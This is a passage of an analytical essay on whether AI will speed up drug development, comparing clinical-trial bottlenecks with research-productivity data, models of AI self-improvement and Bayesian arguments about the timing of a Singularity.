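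So Amodei is right that AI could make trials much shorter, but how much shorter depends on the disease. Trials will also get much shorter only if AI finds drugs with large effects. If it mostly finds more drugs like today's, trials will stay about as long as they are now.

### What regulators accept from simulations

Kurzweil hopes simulated patients will replace most trials. Regulators already accept some simulations, mainly where scientists understand the biology well. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. Scientists know how insulin lowers blood sugar, and they can check the model against readings taken every few minutes.

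Regulators also let companies use predictions to make trials smaller. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a method in which AI predicts how each participant would fare on a placebo. Researchers still assign patients to the drug or the placebo at random, but adjusting for the predictions removes some of the noise from the comparison between the two groups. The fraction by which this reduces the number of patients needed is roughly the square of the correlation between prediction and outcome, so with a correlation of 0.5, a trial needs about a quarter fewer patients.

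Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer who advises regulators, compare two cases in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026). The first is a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine. Laboratory tests can often show that it matches the original so closely that another trial of its benefits would add little, and the FDA increasingly accepts this. The second is a new Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has tested in people. Even if a computer model predicts with high confidence that the drug will help, only a trial can show whether it does. Epstein and Niazi describe the FDA's emerging approach as testing whether a model is credible for the particular decision it supports.

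An AI prediction can also look good in testing and fail in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in some cases it "predicted" sepsis that a doctor had already noticed. A simulator of drug effects could have a similar flaw, and an ordinary trial might be the only way to find it.

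Amodei's proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) are narrower than Kurzweil's. He thinks AI may soon predict toxicity, choose doses and replace some of the patients in comparison groups. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting such methods, so that companies can use them as soon as they work. He also wants regulators to accept more surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about. A good surrogate could save years, but some are misleading. The drug torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol, yet patients who took it died at a higher rate. Researchers also need long trials to establish that an early measurement predicts the real outcome. According to Teslo, it took 12 years to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures, mostly because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay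 for the work.

Amodei fears that AI will produce so many drugs that the approval system will become backlogged. At present, the FDA's review is a small part of the wait. OpenAI's paper reports that the review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9, while the average length of clinical trials rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 in 2014–2018. Regulators could save more time by changing which trials they require and how quickly those can start than by abolishing the review. Teslo recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

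### AI-designed drugs so far

By September 2025, 75 drugs or vaccines from companies that use AI had entered human trials, according to Boston Consulting Group figures in Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Investors had put more than $18 billion into over 200 such companies. None of their discoveries had won FDA approval by July 2026, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026). But in February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used AI to identify an existing arthritis pill, baricitinib, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and the FDA authorised that use in November. The authorisation came so quickly partly because doctors already knew how safe the pill was.

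AI-discovered drugs have had encouraging results in early trials, but these don't yet show that the drugs are more likely to work than others. Dubach, in *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*, puts their success rate in phase 1 at 80 to 90 percent, compared with the usual 40. But phase 1 mainly tests safety. Jayatunga and colleagues, who first reported the high rate in 2024, also looked at phase 2, which tests for benefit. They found a success rate of about 40 percent there, close to the usual one, based on only ten drugs.

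In other industry counts, about half of drugs succeed in phase 1. If AI raised that to 85 percent but did not change success rates in later phases, the share of drugs that go from phase 1 to approval would rise from OpenAI's figure of 7.9 percent to about 13 percent. Companies would welcome this, but it would not make medicine advance ten times as fast. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, but there is still little evidence that it chooses better targets.

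Rentosertib is the best test so far, because AI both chose its target and designed the drug. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, is testing it against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. The drug blocks TNIK, a protein that earlier treatments did not act on. The dates below include the company's plans from July 2026, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

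| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Insilico identifies TNIK as a target | End of 2019 |
| Phase 2a results published | June 2025 |
| First patient in phase 3 | September 2026 |
| Last patient enrolled | November 2028 (planned) |
| First phase 3 results | December 2029 (planned) |
| Approval | September 2030 (hoped for) |

The phase 2a trial mainly tested safety. It split 71 patients among a placebo and three dosing regimens of the drug, according to GeneOnline. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less (PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*). The improvement is striking because the disease normally only gets worse. But each group had only about 18 patients, and with three groups on the drug, the best result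 may be partly due to chance. The investigators called for longer trials with more varied patients, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that its fastest projects produced a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic." If rentosertib is approved on schedule, it will have taken almost 11 years from target to approval. That is only slightly less than the 12 to 15 years OpenAI gives for developing an ordinary drug from start to finish.

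The phase 3 plan also shows that some of the remaining delay is not biological. Each of the 320 patients takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, but Insilico expects to spend 26 months enrolling them at about 50 hospitals, or one patient per hospital every four months. If it could enroll them all in three months, it would have the results nearly two years sooner. AI can help match patients with trials, though Teslo expects only small gains without changes in regulation. The Century of Biology reports that companies such as Formation Bio are trying to use technology to make trials faster and cheaper, so this part of the delay may shrink.

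Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, is as optimistic as Amodei. He expects a "golden era for scientific discovery" within ten years, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). In August 2026 he stopped running Google DeepMind, partly to spend more time on his drug company, Isomorphic Labs (CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI*). The company raised $5 billion in November towards its mission to "Solve All Disease", but it had yet to show that its drugs work in people, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?* Hassabis had promised trials by the end of 2025, but in January he moved the date to the end of 2026 (CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*).

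None of this fairly tests the AI of 2026. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* argues that developers made most of the important decisions about today's trial drugs before AI could affect them. Insilico, for example, chose TNIK before AlphaFold 2 existed. Drugs that researchers design with current models will mostly reach phase 2 near the end of the decade, and their success rate there will be much better evidence than the number of drugs in trials. Until then, advocates can reasonably say that it is too early to judge current AI by the drugs now in trials, but they can't cite those drugs as proof that it works. The industry's own expectations are modest. A survey reported by Axios suggests that the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10 percent in three to five years, far less than a tenfold increase.

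### Why mathematics moved first

In 2026 AI settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Drug companies could use AI that was about as strong, so the difference in results between mathematics and medicine must be due largely to the fields themselves.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, predicted that mathematics would speed up most. Mathematicians need hardly any equipment, and a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds. He estimated that perhaps 90 percent of what holds mathematics back is hard thinking and routine mathematical work. If AI did all of that instantly, the remaining 10 percent would still take as long as before, so mathematics would become ten times as fast.

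The quick check matters most. A program called a proof assistant can test whether every step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it, so AI can try an idea, find out that it fails and try another, at little cost and without hurting anyone. A computer that checked one attempt per second would check about 31 million in the 52 weeks that a single rentosertib patient spends in the trial. Developers can also train the AI on the results so that it gets better at finding proofs.

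Mathematicians also need no new facts about the world, because proofs follow from axioms they already have. But nobody can deduce from existing knowledge how an untried drug will affect a 70-year-old with scarred lungs. A correct proof stays correct, whereas a drug that helped 320 patients may still harm one in 10,000.

Programming is like mathematics in this respect, because a programmer can run a test and see at once whether the code works. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. By June 2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated how fast AI would change work that a computer can check, but their argument about experiments on people still holds.

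Protein structure prediction is the closest thing in biology to a mathematical success. Pushmeet Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, calls bottlenecks like this one "root node" problems. AlphaFold learned from structures laboratories had worked out over decades, and its developers could test it on new structures that other scientists had not yet published. No similar collection links hundreds of thousands of drugs to their effects in patients, and building one would require giving the drugs to patients.

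If progress depends on how quickly researchers can check results, AI should speed up some parts of medicine much sooner than others. Researchers can see within weeks whether a treatment lowers cholesterol or blood sugar, and within months whether it shrinks a tumour. They can also tell quickly whether a drug works against an infection. Prevention of Alzheimer's disease should come later, and treatments for ageing last, because it takes decades to see whether people live longer. Amodei admits in a footnote that AI might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he forecasts without anyone yet knowing it.

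The length of clinical trials is a problem for Kurzweil's forecast that, by 2032, people will gain a year of life expectancy every year. That date is about six years away, less than the median time a new drug spends in clinical development. Unless AI shortens that time drastically, the drugs needed to fulfill the forecast must already be in human trials.

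## Does slow progress in medicine imply slow progress in AI?

Any hope that AI will speed up medicine depends on much stronger AI being built. The critics of 2010 doubted that it would be, partly because medicine had progressed so slowly. Their doubt makes sense if engineers must understand the brain before they can build a thinking machine, because slow progress in biology would then delay them. It also makes sense if drug development is typical of research, because AI researchers should then expect the same decline in results per dollar.

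### If engineers had to understand the brain

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later funded a large brain research institute, thought AI did depend on brain science. In October 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an essay in MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) outlines their argument that human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware. They thought engineers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch, but expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

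Allen and Greaves based their argument on what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need increasingly specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories, so each advance makes the next one harder. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they named cancer research, neuroscience and nuclear fusion as fields where breakthroughs don't arrive when people predict them.

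Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He compared the brain to the pancreas, whose islet cells release insulin. Engineers who want to build an artificial pancreas can work out what one islet cell does and apply that to a large group, without modeling every part of every cell. He thought the brain also repeats its structures on a massive scale, because the genome is far too small to specify each circuit separately. He wanted brain research to suggest methods that AI researchers could use, and did not propose to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He also noted that much of AI had advanced without help from brain research.

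The pancreas is an easy case, though. The function of islet cells is well understood, and a blood test shows whether a substitute works. Nobody had a comparably short description of what the cortex does. Allen and Greaves have been closer to the truth about the pace of brain science. Biologists published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't reproduce all of its behaviour in a computer. In 2024 they completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

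AI researchers did not wait for them. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes how developers now build AI. They train a very large program to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then use other techniques to bring out the abilities it has acquired. The program is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, an idea borrowed from the brain in the 1940s. Training sets the connections, so nobody has to work out what each one should do.

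The developers don't fully understand the result either. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of training. The day after Allen and Greaves published, Lincoln Cannon objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, which turned out not to be needed, but he was right that developers could proceed without full understanding.

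Allen and Greaves thought the complexity brake would also slow attempts to build AI from scratch, since AI researchers would have to discover the principles of thought for themselves. AI Impacts pointed out in 2015 that they had offered no comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, so a reader could not tell how far either field would get by a given date. AI has since advanced enormously while brain science has stayed slow, so slow progress in biology can't have held AI back much. It still counts against forecasts that involve the body directly, such as Kurzweil's prediction that people will merge with AI.

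### Is drug research typical?

A critic can drop the claim about brains and still argue from medicine by treating it as evidence of how research progresses in general. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this argument most carefully in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish caught live in shallow water and bite easily. The remaining fish are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer.

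His first example is drugs. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs, but in the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. His second example is farming. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, but growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent. He thinks earlier researchers had already found the easiest drugs and farming methods, not that later researchers were lazy or badly educated.

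Thorstad expects AI research to face the same decline even when AI systems do the research, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". However clever these systems are, they would start with the easier discoveries already made. He also thinks a single bottleneck could slow overall progress, just as slow trials limit how much cheap sequencing can help drug development.

Thorstad disputes a narrower claim than the critics did in 2010, namely that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. In one model he attacks, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he accepts that falling productivity may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop,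 skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect AI to match human intelligence within a few years.

His drug figures also reflect more than how hard it is to find good ideas. Jack Scannell and his colleagues, who collected them, blamed the decline partly on competition from cheap old drugs and on stricter safety rules. An AI researcher can test a new training method without recruiting patients or waiting to see whether they have heart attacks.

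AI researchers can also test their ideas on better experimental models than drug researchers have. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it used training runs with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power to predict how well the finished system would predict text. Mouse experiments are a less reliable guide to how drugs will work in people. Developers can't predict as well which abilities will come with a given score, but they discover the surprises within weeks of training. If poor laboratory models are a main reason drug research became so expensive, that problem should affect AI research much less.

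### Chips, crops and drugs

The resemblance argument needs evidence from more than one field, and economists have supplied it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, in several industries. Effort is usually measured as an effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. The paper finds that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. That is a fall in research productivity of about 7 percent a year, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity* (2020).

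Farming looks similar. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) reports that American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. In one set of its estimates, the productivity of corn research halved every 8 to 13 years, depending on which spending counted as research. Cotton is an exception, since the productivity of cotton research rose by 2.3 percent a year under one of the two definitions of research spending.

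In drug research, effort grew ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues estimate that productivity fell to an eleventh of its starting level by 2007 and then recovered to a fifth. At the pace of Eroom's law, it would have fallen to about a seventeenth by 2007. Their estimated decline is probably smaller because researchers' wages rose faster than general prices, so the industry's spending paid for fewer extra researchers than the inflation-adjusted totals suggest. They acknowledge that counting new drugs ignores how important each one is. For cancer and heart disease, they instead compared falling death rates with the number of scientific papers.

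Bloom and colleagues measure research output differently for drugs and chips. They count approvals for drugs but percentage growth for chips, so an engineer who doubles the density of a chip with a thousand transistors gets the same credit as one who doubles the density of a chip with a billion. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes this choice of measure as the central issue in the dispute over the paper, because a constant number of researchers could keep improving a technology by equal amounts while its percentage growth fell.

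The choice between counting absolute additions and percentage growth makes an enormous difference for chips. If density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three-million-fold, and so did the number of transistors that engineers added to a chip each year. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so transistors added per researcher still rose about 165,000-fold, and by that measure ideas became far easier to find. Measuring drugs by percentage growth would make the decline in research productivity look steeper, since 30 new drugs are a smaller percentage of a long list than of a short one.

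Kurzweil's law forecasts exponential improvement, so percentage growth is the right measure for testing it. By that measure, the law held for chips even though chip research became far less productive.

### Productivity times effort

Chips kept improving because more people worked on them. Over any period,

progress = research productivity × research effort.

If one factor falls to an eighteenth and the other grows 18-fold, progress continues at the old rate.

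| | Computer chips, 1971–2014 | New drugs, 1970–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 18 times as high | 9 times as high |
| Research productivity | One-eighteenth | One-fifth |
| Progress | Density kept doubling about every two years | About 1.8 times as many approvals a year |

Research productivity fell more in chips than in medicine, yet chips still improved exponentially for four decades. Falling productivity in medicine therefore doesn't imply slow progress in AI, even if productivity falls in AI research too. A critic also has to show that research effort in AI won't grow fast enough to offset the fall.

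The growth in effort mattered a great deal. To see how much, let A be the density of a chip and S the research effort, and suppose that productivity falls as density rises:

growth rate of A = c × S / A^β.

Here c is a constant, and β measures how quickly the problem gets harder. Each time A doubles, researchers need 2^β times as much effort to double it again in the same time. For chips, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 0.2, which means each doubling took about 15 percent more effort than the one before. These increases compounded over more than 21 doublings. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the formula gives a roughly thousandfold rise in density by 2014 instead of a three-million-fold one.

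Human effort can't grow like this forever. Chip research grew by about 7 percent a year, much faster than the population, by drawing people and money from elsewhere. Thorstad calls this unsustainable and notes that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end this decade or thought it already had. If AI progress also had to rely on human researchers, he would have good reason to expect it to slow.

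### What if AI supplies the effort?

Companies can copy AI systems that do research as soon as they have the computers to run them. Better AI systems also do better research, so progress in AI can increase the effort that goes into AI research. Suppose this effort grows in proportion to A, the capability of AI systems. When A doubles, twice as much effort is available, but the next doubling needs 2^β times as much. It therefore takes 2^β / 2 times as long as the previous one.

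Nobody has a reliable estimate of β for AI. The values below, from one set of estimates in the appendix by Bloom and colleagues, show what would happen if AI research resembled each of these fields.

| Field whose difficulty AI research resembles | β | Effort needed for the next doubling | Time for the next doubling if AI supplies the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much | 0.57 times as long |
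| American agriculture | 1.6 | 3 times as much | 1.5 times as long |
| The whole American economy | 2.5 | 5.7 times as much | 2.8 times as long |

If β is below 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If β is above 1, progress slows but doesn't stop. So an intelligence explosion is possible even if Thorstad is right that productivity will fall. To rule one out, he also needs to claim that productivity will fall faster than AI can add effort.

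The row for chips also shows that the model must eventually fail. If the first doubling took two years, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five. Long before that, engineers would run short of something the formula leaves out, such as electricity, factories or room on the chip. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are already about ten atoms wide.

The novelist and former software executive Ramez Naam reached a more pessimistic result. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19 percent, and all the gains together would at most double the first AI's intelligence. But this ceiling depends on every generation designing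 its successor from scratch. If each one could start from the existing design and do only the work of improving it, the same assumption would give β = 2, and intelligence would rise by equal steps with no ceiling. That still isn't an explosion, so Naam is right that an explosion requires difficulty to grow no faster than roughly in proportion to intelligence.

Comparing how fast results and effort have grown gives a rough estimate of β for AI. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it another 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is about a 44-fold gain, or 88 percent a year.

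The effort behind this progress can be measured in researchers or in computing power. Submissions to NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, roughly tripled over the same period. If submissions grew in line with the number of researchers, β is about 0.3 and AI research looks a lot like chip research. But AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, and the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year by common estimates. If computing power for experiments grew as fast and is the right measure of effort, β is about 2.2 and AI research looks more like the whole economy. The same progress therefore implies an explosion if researchers were the scarce input, but a slowdown if computers were.

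Copying AI researchers can relieve a shortage of people much more easily than a shortage of chips. If an AI researcher spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish, a million more copies will add little, which is similar to Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. The copies could still help by choosing more informative experiments.

### What AI's own record showed in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied how fast they are improving. In November 2026, OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predicted samples of its own code that they had not seen in training, measured by log-perplexity, or pretraining loss (lower is better). Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

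Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in capability. OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Its models became able to make major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity once their loss fell below 0.8. Going from 0.91 to 0.8 takes five years at the earlier pace and less than nine months at the later one.

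Something other than AI researchers could explain the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, observes that OpenAI had failed for about two years to make its training runs larger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, people did the work at an ordinary pace and OpenAI used the results all at once. Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the chart in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* supports this. Mowshowitz argues that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier because OpenAI was making most of its progress in later stages of training, which this measure misses. A long stall followed by catching up would look like a sevenfold acceleration even if knowledge had grown steadily.

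OpenAI gives most of the credit to long-term investment in research and computing, and only part to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Catching up should end within about a year, so the stall will no longer explain the falling loss if it is still falling this fast in late 2027.

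A broader index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests of capability, also shows acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR later studied Anthropic from the inside and found that the company's models had been improving at about twice their earlier pace since October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of this second acceleration to AI doing AI research.

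METR's study is the closest thing to a direct test of Thorstad's argument, and METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent a further speedup. But Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks before publication, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to Thorstad's argument. A field can also speed up for a year or two and then reach its limits, as Thorstad would expect.

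Companies are meanwhile adding AI effort quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* values the median researcher's use of AI agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, 62 percent more than in September. Chip research took about seven years to grow that much. Spending on agents is only a loose guide to useful work, but the agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours also rose, from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing some kinds of specialised code. OpenAI says people are still central to the research.

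In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes figures like these as evidence against a fast takeoff. He compares the tasks that agents finish reliably inside OpenAI with the much longer ones that forecasters had projected from tests, a gap that widened between June and October. He thinks testers favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy. His criticism is fair, and it resembles the complaint about drugs that work in a dish and fail in patients. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is hard to call slow. The tests may also be failing at the other extreme. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

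Mathematics raises a more basic doubt about the fishing analogy. OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to get answers to long-standing questions one after another. Mathematicians had worked on many of these questions for decades, so by Thorstad's reasoning only the hardest should have been left. A problem's difficulty seems to depend partly on who is working on it. Pachocki expects something similar in AI research as soon as 2027, because simple ideas there have often gone unnoticed for years. Thorstad could reply that the new models will also run out of problems that are easy for them. That is probably true, but it could happen after AI has far surpassed human researchers.

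### How soon do forecasters expect it?

According to Naam, the forecasting group AI Futures Project projects a singularity fairly soon, both in its scenario *AI 2027* and in recent updates from the group's leaders. Mowshowitz writes that the speedup METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. If the trend continues, he says, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human researchers, may be less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speedup, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Many people shortened their forecasts because of METR's study, so those forecasts depend on it and would share its errors.

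The researcher Ege Erdil has long expected slower change. In a 2025 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Horsepower grew enormously, but so did railways, farms, cities and finance, and each depended on the others. If AI is like that, slower changes in the rest of the world will soon limit the faster research inside a few companies.

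Neither forecast is based on the record of medicine. Erdil is cautious because he expects the slowest necessary step to set the pace, as it does in drug development. But the slow steps he has in mind are in the wider economy, and the length of a drug trial doesn't show how long those steps will take.

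## How much should the medical record change an estimate of the Singularity's date?

Slow progress in medicine can make an early Singularity less likely without ruling one out. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the reduction, which depends on how strongly a forecast implied that treatments would arrive quickly. The same medical record should therefore change some forecasters' estimates a lot and others' hardly at all.

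### The likelihood ratio

An observation favours one hypothesis over a rival if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly, by dividing the observation's probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the rival. If the ratio is 1, the observation favours neither.

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other:

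new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example based on American deaths in 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million people died that year, so the odds that a randomly chosen American died were about 1 to 114. Suppose we learn that the person was at least 75. People that old made up 57 percent of those who died but less than 6 percent of those who lived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. The odds rise to about 1 to 11, or a probability of 8 percent. Although the evidence is strong, death was so unlikely to begin with that the person probably survived.

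The numbers in that example come from death records. No comparable records exist for the Singularity, so forecasters have to judge how probable an observation would be under each hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, people can sometimes put upper and lower bounds on a likelihood ratio even when the hypotheses are too vague to give exact values. It therefore makes sense to try several numbers and see which conclusions hold for all of them.

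### Three hypotheses about AI and medicine

A hypothetical forecaster in 2010 is weighing three hypotheses, in which "soon" means by 2045. The forecaster assigns each a prior (its probability before the evidence), then learns that few treatments have followed the sequencing of the human genome. All the numbers here are chosen to show the arithmetic, not estimated from data.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of few treatments | Product | New probability |
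|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI and medicine both accelerate soon | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| B: AI accelerates soon but medicine lags | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| C: neither accelerates soon | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The products add up to 0.66, and dividing each one by that total gives the new probabilities.

The probability of A falls to less than a third of its prior value, because treatments would probably be plentiful if A were true. But the chance that AI accelerates soon, which is the sum of A and B, falls only from 0.60 to 0.45, because the lack of treatments is almost as likely under B as under C. The likelihood ratio between B and C is 0.8 divided by 0.9, or 0.89, so the lack of treatments is only weak evidence for C over B.

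How much forecasters should lower their estimate therefore depends on how they divided the original 0.60 between A and B. If they put all of it on A, because they thought the same forces drove progress in both fields, the chance that AI accelerates soon falls to 0.25. If they put all of it on B, it falls only to 0.57. Kurzweil was close to the first position in 2001, when he applied his law to all technology. Someone who accepts I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines can take the second.

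To turn these probabilities into dates, suppose that AI has the same chance of taking off each year until it does. A 0.60 chance by 2045 then puts the median date at about 2036, and a 0.45 chance puts it at about 2050. The evidence is fairly weak, with a likelihood ratio of 0.56 between "AI soon" and C, but it moves the median by 14 years because the probability is spread thinly over several decades.

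The example leaves out a fourth possibility, that medicine accelerates and AI doesn't, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the other three. *Bayes rule odds form*, an online tutorial, makes the same point with a murder mystery, in which the relative odds of three suspects are correct however the detective divides the remaining probability among everyone else.

### Changing the numbers

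The 0.2 for A is the easiest number to dispute. Medical discoveries usually take more than twenty years to reach patients, so someone who believed A could have expected few treatments by 2010. So could someone who thinks AI will come first and then speed up medicine. If the probability of few treatments given A is 0.7, the combined probability of A and B falls only to 0.56, and the median date moves to about 2040 instead of 2050.

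If A predicts few treatments at first and many later, as this defence holds, a shortage later on will count heavily against A. Kurzweil also can't use the defence for everything he said, because he gave early dates for rapid gains in life expectancy.

Direct evidence about AI can easily outweigh the medical evidence. For example, the forecaster in the first result might now see AI progressing fast, which has a probability of 0.8 under both A and B, and 0.2 under C.

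| Case | A | B | C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Few treatments | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Few treatments, but A expected few at first | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Few treatments, then fast AI progress | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The medical evidence cuts the odds of "AI soon" by less than half, and the AI evidence then multiplies them by four, so the probability ends up higher than it started.

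A sceptic could reply that AI might progress this fast for a few years and then stall. If the probability of fast progress under C is 0.5, then A and B have a combined probability of only 0.57. Some evidence suggests that 0.5 is too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI went on to make on four tests, and the experts gave it 24.6 percent. The forecasters were not assuming C, so their figures are only a rough guide, but they show how much the progress surprised people who expected AI to advance more slowly.

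### Choosing the field after seeing the results

The calculation treats "few treatments" as the result of a test that somebody chose in advance. If critics instead look through many technologies and write about the most disappointing one, the same observation is worth much less. Suppose A is true and each of ten technologies independently has a 0.2 chance of disappointing people after ten years. The chance that at least one disappoints is

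1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

Even if technology were accelerating broadly, a critic free to pick the field could nearly always find a failure.

The critics of 2010 wrote about genomics because its record looked bad on a big anniversary. But Clinton had promised a medical revolution in 2000, and Kurzweil had used genomics to forecast longer lives in 2001, before anyone knew how it would turn out. Kurzweil chose the example himself, so it is fair for critics to check it.

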